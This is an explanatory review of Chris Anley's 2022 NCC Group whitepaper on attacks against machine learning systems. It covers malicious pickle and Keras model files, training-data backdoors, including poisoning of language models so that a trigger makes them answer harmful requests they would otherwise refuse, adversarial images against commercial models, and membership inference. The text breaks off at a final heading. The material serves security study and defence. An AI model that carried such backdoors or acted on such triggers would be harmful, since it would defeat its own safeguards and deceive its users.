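# "Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems": Chris Anley's 2022 NCC Group whitepaper

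## What is the paper, and who was it written for?

*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, by Chris Anley (2022), is a 48-page whitepaper about how people attack software that learns from examples and how its owners can defend it. NCC Group, a security consultancy based in Manchester with about 1,800 employees, published it on 6 July 2022. Much of the company's work is breaking into clients' systems, with permission, and reporting how it got in. The abstract fairly describes the paper as "a set of notes and research projects". It contains short explanations of attacks, small experiments, lists of defences, a glossary and a very long reading list.

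Anley wrote the paper to give academics a view from industry and to give security practitioners material for auditing machine learning systems and reviewing their code. He told the security news site The Daily Swig that NCC Group's customers had been increasingly deploying such systems since about 2015, when there was plenty of academic literature but little practical discussion of their security.

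Anley's background is in ordinary software security. He was a founder of NGSSoftware, a London research consultancy, and O'Reilly's *About the Authors* credits him with finding flaws in Windows, Oracle and SQL Server, among other products. The firm was founded in 2001 and had 52 employees when NCC Group bought it in November 2008 for up to £10.0 million, according to NCC Group's *Third leading security and testing operation acquired* (2008). He was still NCC Group's chief scientist in February 2026, when he gave evidence to a UK parliamentary committee on a cyber security bill, as NCC Group (2026) reported. Four pages of the whitepaper reflect this background, covering problems that any web application can have, such as passwords left in source code and database queries that an attacker can rewrite.

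NCC Group had covered some of the same material in October 2017, when it published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a much shorter paper by two of its staff, Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis (2017). They described how altered road signs and inaudible voice commands could fool a classifier, and worried about people trusting automated decisions too readily. They closed with ten questions for anyone buying or installing a machine learning product, including whether the vendor has tested it against deliberate attack and how old its training data is. Anley's paper is more technical, and its advice is mostly for testers.

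### The basics, with a door lock

We can explain most of the vocabulary with the example of an office door lock that opens when its camera sees the face of someone who works there. Anley built a crude face-recognition system of this kind for one of his experiments, with himself as the only person allowed in.

The maker of such a lock trains it on examples rather than writing rules about noses and eyebrows. The maker collects a *training set*, here many photographs of staff labelled "access granted" and many of other people labelled "access denied". A program then adjusts a large collection of numbers until most of the photographs get the right label. The result is a *model*, which consists of an architecture (the sequence of calculations the lock performs on a picture) and the numbers set during training. A model is usually stored in a single file. The maker also keeps some photographs out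 of training and tests the lock on them, because a model can do well on the faces it learned from but badly on new ones, a fault called overfitting.

This model is a *classifier*, since it assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a raw number for each class, and the softmax formula commonly converts these numbers into *confidence scores*, which are probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their sum. Suppose a face gets 3 for "granted" and 0 for "denied". The confidence in "granted" is then e³ / (e³ + e⁰), or about 0.95, and the confidence in "denied" is about 0.05. The owner chooses a threshold, say 0.9, above which the door opens. Raising it keeps out more strangers but also shuts out more staff. An attacker who can see the scores, and not only whether the door opens,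 learns more from each attempt, because a small rise in the "granted" score shows that the last change to the picture helped.

Someone outside can only hold things up to the camera and watch what happens. Security people call an attack from this position a *black-box* attack. Anley explains the attacks specific to machine learning mainly from this position, because testers are typically in it during a security assessment. Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis had a further reason for testing this way. Even someone who has all the numbers in a neural network (a model with many layers of simple calculations) can rarely tell from them why it made a decision, and vendors are protective of their products anyway. They thought the best available method was to send in many samples, some of them altered, and count both kinds of error, strangers admitted and staff refused.

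A black-box test that finds nothing is weak reassurance. Anley notes that one of his own attacks would be much more efficient with access to the model itself, so an intruder who has copied the model file may succeed where the tester failed. Some of the attacks in the paper also happen before the model is deployed.

### What Anley claims

The introduction lists four contributions. One is a six-page taxonomy of attacks. Another is the collection of references, which Anley sorted by type of attack and then by year so that readers can follow how attacks and defences developed. The collection and the full bibliography take up the last 15 pages, nearly a third of the document. A day after publishing the paper, Anley (2022) called the collection "possibly too large" in *Five Essential Machine Learning Security Papers* and cut it to five papers for beginners.

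The paper also describes software libraries whose model files can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads them, with examples from scikit-learn, Keras, PyTorch and TensorFlow, all widely used tools for building models. Anley concedes that the mechanisms were already documented to some extent, but claims that the wider machine learning community had not understood what they meant for security. NCC Group also reproduced results from four research papers, on adversarial perturbation (Goodfellow), membership inference (Shokri), model inversion (Fredrikson) and backdoors (Chen). The list for beginners includes all of these papers except Shokri's.

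The paper doesn't introduce a new kind of attack, and Anley doesn't claim that it does. He says he chose the simplest and most obvious method for his perturbation algorithm, and that the noteworthy part is that it works at all.

Under the heading "Is this worth worrying about?" he then draws what he calls "several uncomfortable truths" from the literature. There are three:

- Training a system on sensitive data "appears to be fundamentally unsafe", because attackers can often recover the data in one way or another.
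- Neural network classifiers appear to be brittle: small, deliberate changes to an input easily force them into wrong answers. Countermeasures exist, but researchers report that these cost accuracy and may open the model to other attacks.
- Remote attackers can extract high-fidelity copies of a trained model by sending it inputs and observing the results.

Anley adds that exploiting these weaknesses "is not always possible due to various mitigations that may be in place", but considers the attacks certainly viable in practice.

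Anley bases the three claims on the reading list rather than on his own experiments, so they are a practitioner's summary of the field. His later pages are more careful than the headlines. He states the claim about copying without an "appears", but writes in the taxonomy that near-perfect copies of neural networks are only sometimes possible, and under considerable constraints. He does list a defence for sensitive data there, differential privacy, which is a family of methods that limit how much any single record can affect the trained model. He warns that its guarantees are extremely narrow and that it can be hard to implement. "Fundamentally unsafe" is probably best read as a working rule, and it matches the first defence he lists against data extraction, which is to keep sensitive items out of the training set where possible.

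### Nine classes of attack

In 2022 the field had no settled vocabulary. Microsoft and Harvard researchers had published one list of terms, the US standards institute NIST had drafted another, and a European standards body was working on a third. Anley used standard terms where he found them and ended up with nine classes.

| Class | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Malicious model | Gets the victim to load a model that carries harmful code or hidden behaviour |
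| Data poisoning | Changes the training set so that the model learns what the attacker wants |
| Adversarial perturbation | Alters an input so that, for example, the lock takes a stranger for an employee |
| Training data extraction | Works out from a model's answers what its training set contained |
| Model stealing | Copies the model, either from its answers or by taking the file |
| Overmatching, or "master prints" | Makes one fingerprint or face that opens many people's locks |
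| Inference by covariance | Learns what one person did from the recommendations that a service gives |
| Denial of service | Overloads the system or runs up its owner's bill |
| Model repurposing | Puts a legitimate model to a use that its makers reject |

The classes overlap. Backdoors appear under both malicious models and data poisoning, because an attacker can plant one by altering either the finished model or its training data. The classes also mix methods, such as data poisoning, with goals, such as model stealing. This matters little for a tester's checklist, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to count incidents by class.

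Most of the paper covers malicious models, poisoning, and attacks that query a finished model. The other four classes together take up about a page.

### Master prints

A master print is a real or artificial fingerprint that matches many people. It works because phones and similar devices have small sensors that capture only part of a finger, so the device stores several partial prints per finger and accepts a new one if it matches any of them. With n fingers on file and k partial prints of each, an impostor gets n × k chances to match.

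*DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) showed how to make such prints as complete images. The researchers trained a neural network to turn a list of 100 numbers into a realistic fingerprint. A search program then tried many lists, counted how many people each print matched in a commercial fingerprint system, and drew the next batch of lists from around the best ones. Each search ran for three days. A single print matched 23% of the people in the dataset when the system was set to accept one in a thousand mismatched pairs, and 77% when it was set to accept one in a hundred. Each person had 12 partial prints on file, so if the comparisons were independent, an ordinary print from the wrong finger would match about 1.2% and 11% of the time at those settings.

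The evidence on faces, which matter for the door lock, is mixed. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) used a similar search and found single faces that matched more than 20% of the identities in a standard test set. But *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) reported that a master face made against one recognition model did little better against a different model than an impostor who made no effort. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reported a more worrying result, in which ten attack faces together matched about 57 to 58% of 2,500 people whose faces had not been used to make them.

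The 2022 and 2023 results need not conflict, because the first concerns new recognition models and the second concerns new people. Anley defines the class as inputs that match in "multiple separate trained systems". If a thousand offices buy the same lock and enrol different staff, the 2023 figure is the closer guide. If the locks come from different makers, the 2022 result suggests that one face won't open many of them. Researchers were still studying the subject in August 2026, when *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* appeared.

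Anley knows of few effective defences. He suggests gathering several distinct samples of each print and training on the most unusual ones. I would stress the selection to any implementer, because a device that stores every sample gives an attacker more chances.

### Recommendations, sponges and repurposed models

Inference by covariance is an attack on services that make recommendations, such as shops and video sites. Their recommendations depend on what other customers do, so they can reveal information about those customers. An attacker can watch the recommendations change over time, or can create fake accounts ("sibyls", in Anley's spelling) that resemble one target. If an obscure medical book then appears among the fake accounts' recommendations, the target may well have bought it. Anley's defences are to show fewer recommendations and to consider limiting them to popular items, because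 an unpopular item points more strongly to an individual.

Denial of service means making a system slow, unavailable or prohibitively expensive to run. Machine learning is vulnerable because it needs a lot of computation and cloud providers charge for nearly every resource. An attacker can design a "sponge" input that uses an unexpected amount of processor time, storage or energy. Often this isn't necessary, since automating normal use at a fairly modest scale may be enough to cause harm. Anley recommends limiting the rate of requests and using authentication and auditing to detect and block the attempts.

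Model repurposing means taking a model that works as intended and using it for a task its creators never agreed to. For example, someone might use a face recogniser to discriminate against people, a fraud detector to refine fraudulent transactions until they pass, or a text generator to produce abuse. An owner who runs the model as an online service can check who is using it and cut off their access. For a published model, Anley offers no safeguard beyond some form of legal restriction, which deters only people who fear being sued.

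## How can an attacker plant something in a model before it is used?

An attacker can hide harmful code in the model file or tamper with the examples the model learns from. The hidden code runs on the victim's computer as soon as someone loads the model. A model trained on tampered examples contains no harmful code and behaves normally until the attacker gives it the right input.

### How loading a file can run code

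A newly trained model exists only in a computer's memory. To keep it, a program has to turn it into a file that can be loaded later, which is called *serialization*. Python, the main language of machine learning, has a built-in serialization format called *pickle*. A pickle file is a sequence of small instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file, to rebuild the original object in memory.

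Some of these instructions import a Python function and call it. This has legitimate uses, and *Pickleball* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Suppose a model keeps its numbers in a separate file. Its programmer can write a special method that returns a function for reading the file, along with the file's name as the argument. Pickle calls this method when it saves the model, and records the function's name and the argument. When someone loads the model, pickle finds the function by name, calls it with that argument and puts the result into the rebuilt object.

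Pickle doesn't check whether the function is safe. An attacker can write a file that names a function for running operating-system commands, and the victim's computer will run the attacker's command when it loads the file. This is *arbitrary code execution*, the ability to run any program on someone else's machine. Security researchers have warned publicly about this risk in pickle since 2011.

Anley goes through the popular libraries one at a time. NCC Group got an attack working in every case he describes, though the paper doesn't include the attack code. Scikit-learn and PyTorch both usually save models as pickles. PyTorch users can instead save a *state dictionary*, a table of the model's learned numbers, and supply the architecture from their own code. That file should hold only numbers, but PyTorch loaded it with the same function it used for whole models, so the attack on whole models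 worked on state dictionaries too.

Keras recommended a different format, HDF5, whose files often end in ".h5". These files store the model's architecture as well as its numbers, and a Keras architecture can include a *Lambda layer*, a step in the network that runs any Python function the designer chooses. An attacker can add a Lambda layer containing a harmful function, which runs when the victim loads the file, even if they never train the model or give it an input.

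### How a victim comes to load the wrong file

Some services let users choose which model to load, either deliberately or by mistake. In Anley's example, a program builds a file path from a fixed folder, a name supplied by the user and the ending ".h5". The programmer expects a name like "classifier_v2", but an attacker can supply one that moves up through parent folders to a different file, perhaps one they uploaded earlier through another part of the application. User-supplied web addresses carry the same risk, because several libraries have functions that fetch a model from any address.

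The other main route is through downloaded models. Training is expensive, so many people start from a model that someone else has trained. An attacker can upload a malicious model to a public store or add malicious code to an existing model. Once the code runs, it can read training data, change other models on the same system, mine cryptocurrency or give the attacker a way into the rest of the network.

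Attackers can also be insiders. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, cites an intern at ByteDance who attacked the company's large training runs, partly by putting such code into *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that engineers save during training.

### Training servers that took work from anyone

Developers often spread training over many machines. TensorFlow's developers warned in its documentation that the default server for this accepted connections from anywhere and ran whatever it received without checks. TensorFlow had no operation for running commands directly, but it had operations for reading and writing files. Anley notes that file access usually lets an attacker run commands anyway, since the attacker can read a file that contains passwords or access keys.

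In MXNet, another machine learning library, a machine taking part in training could send the server a pickle containing an optimizer, the rule for updating the model's numbers. The server ran the pickle without checking who had sent it.

This was deliberate, because the developers expected users to put the servers behind firewalls and private networks. Anley argues that the servers often aren't isolated in this way, because many companies feed data from their live product back into training and run both in one cloud environment, where the machines can reach each other. He gives no figures for how common this is. He advises keeping training machines on a separate network.

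### Safer loading since 2022

In September 2022, two months after Anley's paper, Hugging Face, which runs the largest public store of models, released a file format called safetensors. A safetensors file contains only a model's numbers, so loading it takes very few kinds of operation. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure after independent audits.

PyTorch instead restricted what a pickle may do. Its *weights-only* loading, introduced in version 1.13 in November 2022, calls only the functions on a short approved list, which covers what a plain state dictionary needs. Users had to switch it on themselves until PyTorch (2025) made it the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025. Models saved whole now fail to load unless the user turns the protection off or approves the extra functions.

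Weights-only loading was itself flawed in version 2.5.1 and earlier, where an attacker could use it to run code, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws. Users who had switched it on before 2.6 were therefore less safe than they thought, and OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* notes that PyTorch's documentation treated the setting as safe. Another flaw let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code until version 2.10, which PyTorch (2026) released on 21 January 2026. Fixes can take a long time to reach users, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of that operating system, bookworm and trixie, as still vulnerable.

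PyTorch can also fetch models together with their code from online repositories. According to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*, it now prompts the user before running code from a repository that is not on the trusted list. Earlier versions could run such code after only a warning.

Keras has a *safe mode* that is meant to block harmful Lambda layers, but it has had several flaws. The security company JFrog described one in March 2025, in *Bypassing safe_mode Mitigation to Achieve Arbitrary Code Execution*, and OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* records a way around Keras's fix for an earlier flaw. *CVE-2025-9905*, published in September 2025 by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the flaw closest to Anley's work. Keras ignored the safe-mode setting when it read H5 files, so code in a Lambda layer ran anyway, and Anley's example still worked with safe mode on three years after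 he published it. Checkmarx's *CVE-2025-9905* lists the affected versions as 3.0.0 to 3.11.2.

### Pickle is still common

Kellas and colleagues looked at the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 44.9% contained a pickle model. Many of these also offered a safetensors version, but the repositories with only pickles had more than 400 million downloads a month.

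The researchers then checked whether weights-only loading would accept the files in the most popular pickle-only repositories. Of the 1,426 repositories they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that weights-only loading would refuse. One was a popular tool for finding names in English text, made with a library called flair, which turns weights-only loading off so that its models will work. Users must then rely on Hugging Face's scanner, which flags parts of the file as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was harmless by reading its operations and flair's source code, which few users will do.

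Their own tool, PickleBall, makes a separate list of approved functions for each kind of model. It reads the source code of the library that made the model to work out which functions a harmless file of that kind could need, then replaces Python's normal pickle loader with one that blocks everything else. The researchers compared it with PyTorch's loader and two scanners, using 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries.

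| Tool | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

PickleBall stopped every attack and accepted 79.8% of the harmless models, against 62.3% for weights-only loading. Of the 51 harmless models it wrongly refused, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, mostly because their files name functions inconsistently. PickleBall added a median of 1.75% to loading time. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before they could analyze them, so using it can still require manual work. They also can't rule out that an attacker could build something harmful out of approved functions, though they know of no such attack.

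The test results may overstate how well the scanners detect malicious models. Of the 84 malicious models tested, 82 came from earlier projects that had used scanners to find them on Hugging Face, so the results provide little evidence about malware that no scanner has found.

Anley advised treating a downloaded model like downloaded code by checking where it came from, having it cryptographically signed, and scanning it for malware if possible. The principle has held up well, but the measures are not equally good. Scanners work from lists of known dangerous functions and miss anything not listed. A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, which is little help against an insider authorized to sign. The strongest protection is a file format that cannot contain code. Anley's list doesn't include this, and safetensors, one such format, didn't exist when he wrote.

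But even a perfectly safe format protects only the computer that loads the model. The numbers inside can still have been trained to misbehave.

### The flat cap

A *backdoor* in a model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen *trigger*. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data.

Anley demonstrated this on his face-recognition lock. After checking that it worked, he added pictures of various people in flat tweed caps to the "access granted" class and retrained the model. The new version let in almost anyone wearing a flat cap. It still let Anley in and refused strangers without caps. Many of the "granted" pictures now showed a cap, so the model had learned to associate caps with access.

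Anley doesn't say how many pictures he used or how many people he tried, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how much effort it takes. We need the research he was copying for that, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). In it, Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model or its training set and can only add a few pictures. They used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They pasted sunglasses onto pictures of various faces, labelled them all as one target person, and trained a face recogniser on the result.

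With 57 poisoned pictures, the system identified about 90% of faces wearing those glasses as the target person, counting only answers with a confidence above 0.85. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model, so a routine accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. Other glasses never set it off, but Anley doesn't report trying other hats.

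Fifty-seven pictures is about one in 10,000 of the whole training set. But the dataset had an average of about 470 pictures per person, so roughly one in ten of the pictures labelled as the target would have shown a stranger in sunglasses. Chen and colleagues made the glasses harder to spot by blending them in at 20% strength during training, then used solid ones in the attack, though the faces in the training pictures still didn't match the label. With 57 pictures, this worked for one pair of sunglasses but only 7.25% of the time for a large pair of black-framed glasses. With 577 pictures, it worked more than 90% of the time for every pair they tried.

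They also tested real glasses on five friends, photographed from five angles. For each friend, the system trained on 40 poisoned pictures, 20 of them real photographs of the other four. Two of the five then fooled it every time when wearing sunglasses, but the other three didn't reach 100% even with 200 poisoned pictures. Real glasses are therefore a less dependable trigger than pasted ones, although someone trying to get through a door may need only one angle that works.

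Simple defences did badly. Counting the pictures per person didn't help, because the counts were already very uneven. Removing the 5% of pictures furthest from the average removed none of the poisoned ones in the two attacks the researchers tested. Retraining only the last layer of a model already trained on clean data gave mixed results. The sunglasses attack then needed 230 pictures to pass a 90% success rate, but an attack that blended a random pattern over the whole image needed only 11.

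### How many poisoned examples does it take?

Later work suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

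A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model, where the backdoor made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

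In a summary with the same title, Davies and Gal (2025) wrote that the attack works "regardless of model size or training data volume". That somewhat overstates the evidence, since the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether such backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, though more training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

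Clean data can also make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read handwritten digits. The training data included 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch added, all labelled as 7, and correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model mistook a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 for a 7 in 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 raised this rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

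The likely reason is that the patch always appeared with a digit from 0 to 4 in the poisoned pictures, so the model couldn't learn from them whether the patch or the digit determined the label "7". Clean pictures of the same digits let it link the label to the patch. Anley's "access denied" pictures may have had the same effect, since they showed strangers' faces without caps.

The effect was stronger in a language model. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on only these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time.

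Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for how much of the behaviour gets through:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76. The formula captures the pattern but not every result. For instance, one model learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

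These results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues, who never trained on poison alone. Their main fine-tuning tests used equal numbers of poisoned requests and harmful requests that had no trigger and ended in a refusal, so the model could always compare the two. But Clarke and colleagues used small models and poison they had made themselves, and nobody has yet shown the effect in the full training of a large model.

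### Can anyone check the data?

Anley advises making reasonable checks on where training data comes from and not letting third parties change it. A company that photographs its own staff for a door lock can do both, but one that trains a language model on the public web can't do the second, because third parties wrote nearly all of the text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which is far more than 250 documents.

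It is also hard to say how a buyer should check a supplier's data. A buyer might train a test model on the data and look for bad behaviour, but Clarke and colleagues showed that data can pass this test and still create a backdoor once the buyer mixes it with other data. Reading the examples may not help either, since the number lists contained no German. Testing the full mixture makes more sense, although the tester still has to guess the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing anything that marks where an example came from, such as a template or tag, before mixing data from several sources, but they haven't tested this.

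Small datasets are easier. Anyone who opened Anley's "access granted" folder would have seen a lot of strangers in flat caps.

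## What can an attacker do just by querying a finished model?

An outsider without access to the model file or the training data can still send inputs to a finished model and study its outputs. Anley tried three such attacks. He altered pictures until a model misclassified them, reconstructed a signature that a model had learned to recognise, and worked out which hospital records a model had been trained on. He also describes, but did not test, ways to copy a model and to make a language model repeat its training text.

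### From dog to golf cart

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small, chosen change to an input that makes a model give the wrong answer. Anley found his by *hill climbing*, a search that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. It needs the model's confidence scores but no knowledge of how the model works. To pass off a dog as a golf cart, the program does the following:

1. Add random noise to 5% of the pixels and check the model's confidence in "golf cart".
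2. If the confidence has risen, keep the new picture and start again from step 1.
3. If not, try fresh noise, up to four times in all.
4. After four failures, halve the share of pixels and try four more times, continuing down to 0.0001%.
5. Stop when the confidence reaches 99%.

Halving the noise level from 5% down to 0.0001% gives 16 levels, so a round takes at most 64 queries. Some of these are probably wasted, because many image classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, and at that size the last four levels amount to less than one pixel.

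The printed pseudocode is wrong because it never updates the score that a new picture has to beat. A program that followed it literally would accept any picture better than the original, even one worse than the last, and would never stop. Anley's description in words is correct, so he probably left out a line.

Anley ran the search on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. The model first labelled a picture as a Bernese mountain dog with 73% confidence. After about three minutes, it labelled the altered picture as a golf cart with 99% confidence, though the picture was visibly noisy. A second version of the search went through the picture pixel by pixel, making the smallest change to each that raised the model's confidence in the wrong label. This changed the label on another picture from hamster (90%) to burrito (99%) with much less visible noise.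 Anley doesn't say how many queries either attack took, but a full pass over the picture would need at least 50,000.

Anley lists this among his reproductions of earlier research, but he reproduced the effect and not the method. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated the change directly:

change = ε × sign(gradient)

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the model's error, and ε is the size of the change. Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, but the attack then takes only one step. One network misread 89.4% of the altered pictures of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

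Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why such small changes work. Much of a neural network's computation is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. If a picture has n pixels and the weights have an average size of m, changing every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the total raises it by ε × m × n. With 10,000 pixels, weights of 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the total rises by 10. Random noise raises the total at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels out. Anley's search still works because it keeps only the random changes that help, but it needs many more tries.

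### Training a model to resist

The obvious defence is *adversarial training*, which generates altered pictures during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but only against the same one-step attack. Anley suggests considering a later version of the method.

Adversarially trained models still make many more mistakes than ordinary ones on normal pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the most robust model got 93.6% of normal pictures right and 75.28% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model got 99.5% of normal pictures right, so the robust model made roughly 13 times as many mistakes on them. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models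 averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack and 73.1% on normal pictures, which was 8.5 points below ordinary models with the same or a similar design.

Larger models and more training data improve robustness to altered pictures. But *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence of a ceiling near 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, partly because some of the altered pictures fool people too.

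These scores also cover only tiny changes, at most 8 steps out of 255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. Anley's search has no such limit, so a model with a good score might still classify his noisy image of a dog as a golf cart.

Commercial models that read both pictures and text remain vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used gradients from publicly available models to make pictures, then tried them on products including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or accept sexual images, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. Their technique dates from 2016 and requires no queries to the target while the attacker is making the picture. If a service monitors for heavy use, this makes the technique more practical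 than hill climbing.

### Recovering a signature

*Model inversion* uses a similar search to learn about the training data. Anley trained a model on two classes of signature, then tried to recover one of them by submitting pictures and watching the scores. Unrestricted hill climbing would probably have produced noise that happened to score well, so he started from a signature he already had. To keep it looking like handwriting, he let the program move black pixels only to spots next to other black pixels, without adding or removing any. The strokes gradually drifted toward the target signature.

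Anley calls the result "reasonably recognisable", though noisy. He gives no measure of success, such as the final confidence score or how many people could match the result to the real signature. It is also unclear whether the method would work on a bank's system with thousands of customers.

He adapted 2015 work by Fredrikson and colleagues, who recovered a recognisable face from a face-recognition system. Faces and signatures suit the attack because each class represents one person. Inversion produces a typical example of a class, not a training record, so it reveals much less about any individual when a class contains thousands of people.

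Shokri, Stronati and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) that some inferences of this general kind aren't the model maker's fault. If a model has learned a real link between people's appearance and a disease, anyone can use that link to make guesses about people who were never in the training data. The maker can't prevent this and still have a useful model. But this argument doesn't help the owner of the signature, because a typical example of that class is the owner's signature.

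### Was this patient in the data?

*Membership inference* means working out whether a model was trained on a particular record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they have the disease. The attack works because models, especially overfitted ones, often behave differently on examples they were trained on.

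Shokri and colleagues invented a way to detect this difference:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training set and uses it to train several *shadow models* that imitate the target.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with records it trained on and records it didn't, and labels the answers "in" or "out".
3. The attacker trains an *attack model* to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
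4. The attacker sends the record of interest to the target and gives the target's answer to the attack model.

An attacker without similar data can sometimes generate it by hill climbing, keeping made-up records that the target model classifies with high confidence. Shokri and colleagues' pseudocode for this search includes the line missing from Anley's version.

A simpler attack treats every record with a high enough confidence score as a member. According to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), this is nearly as accurate as shadow training.

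Anley mistakenly writes that the technique uses one shadow model per class. Shokri and colleagues trained one *attack* model per class, because the pattern of scores differs between classes. They chose the number of shadow models separately, since adding more makes the attack more accurate but takes more computation. They used 10 for hospital data with 100 classes, and 100 for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes. Anley trained 10 shadow models for a target with 10 classes, so the mistake may affect only his explanation.

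Anley's target model used a patient's name, age, gender, condition and treatment to predict how many days they would stay in hospital. All the records were synthetic. His results for the ten classes add up to 6,530 of 8,000 members and 6,601 of 8,000 non-members correctly identified, an accuracy of 82%. For shopping data, Shokri and colleagues reported 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's. Anley doesn't report how overfitted his model was. Including names may also have made the attack easier, because a name can single out a record without helping to predict the length of stay.

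### Why 82% is less than it sounds

Half of Anley's test records were members. A real attacker might have a long list of people, few of whom were in the training set. Suppose the list has 10,000 names and 1 in 100 is a member. At Anley's error rates, the results would be:

| | Members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as members | 82 | 1,731 | 1,813 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 8,169 | 8,187 |
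| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about 4.5% of the people flagged would be members. The attacker would have narrowed the list but couldn't be confident that any one person on it was a member.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that an attack should be judged by how many training-set members it identifies while raising very few false alarms. They compare two imaginary attacks, one that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both are 50.05% accurate overall, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

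They found the same problem in real attacks. A simple threshold attack on CIFAR-10 was about 60% accurate overall, but only 48% of the pictures it rated most likely to be members were members. When they retested Shokri and colleagues' attack, allowing one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, it found 0.3% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

Carlini and colleagues' own attack found 8.4% and 27.6%. It trains many shadow models with and without the record in question, then checks which group the target's answer resembles more. This accounts for records that are easy to classify whether or not the model was trained on them. If 1 in 100 records on a list were members, about 46% of those the attack flagged on CIFAR-10 would be members. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) still uses this standard and warns that an attack with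 good average results may be unsuitable for a privacy audit if most of its positive findings are unsupported.

Anley includes the newer attack in his taxonomy, but he tested the older one and reported its results at only one setting. In his table, some patients appear more exposed than others. The attack was right about all 49 records in the lowest and highest classes, but only 24 of those were non-members. That is too few non-members to establish a low false-alarm rate, since an attack with a 10% rate would have about an 8% chance of getting all 24 right.

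### Membership inference on language models

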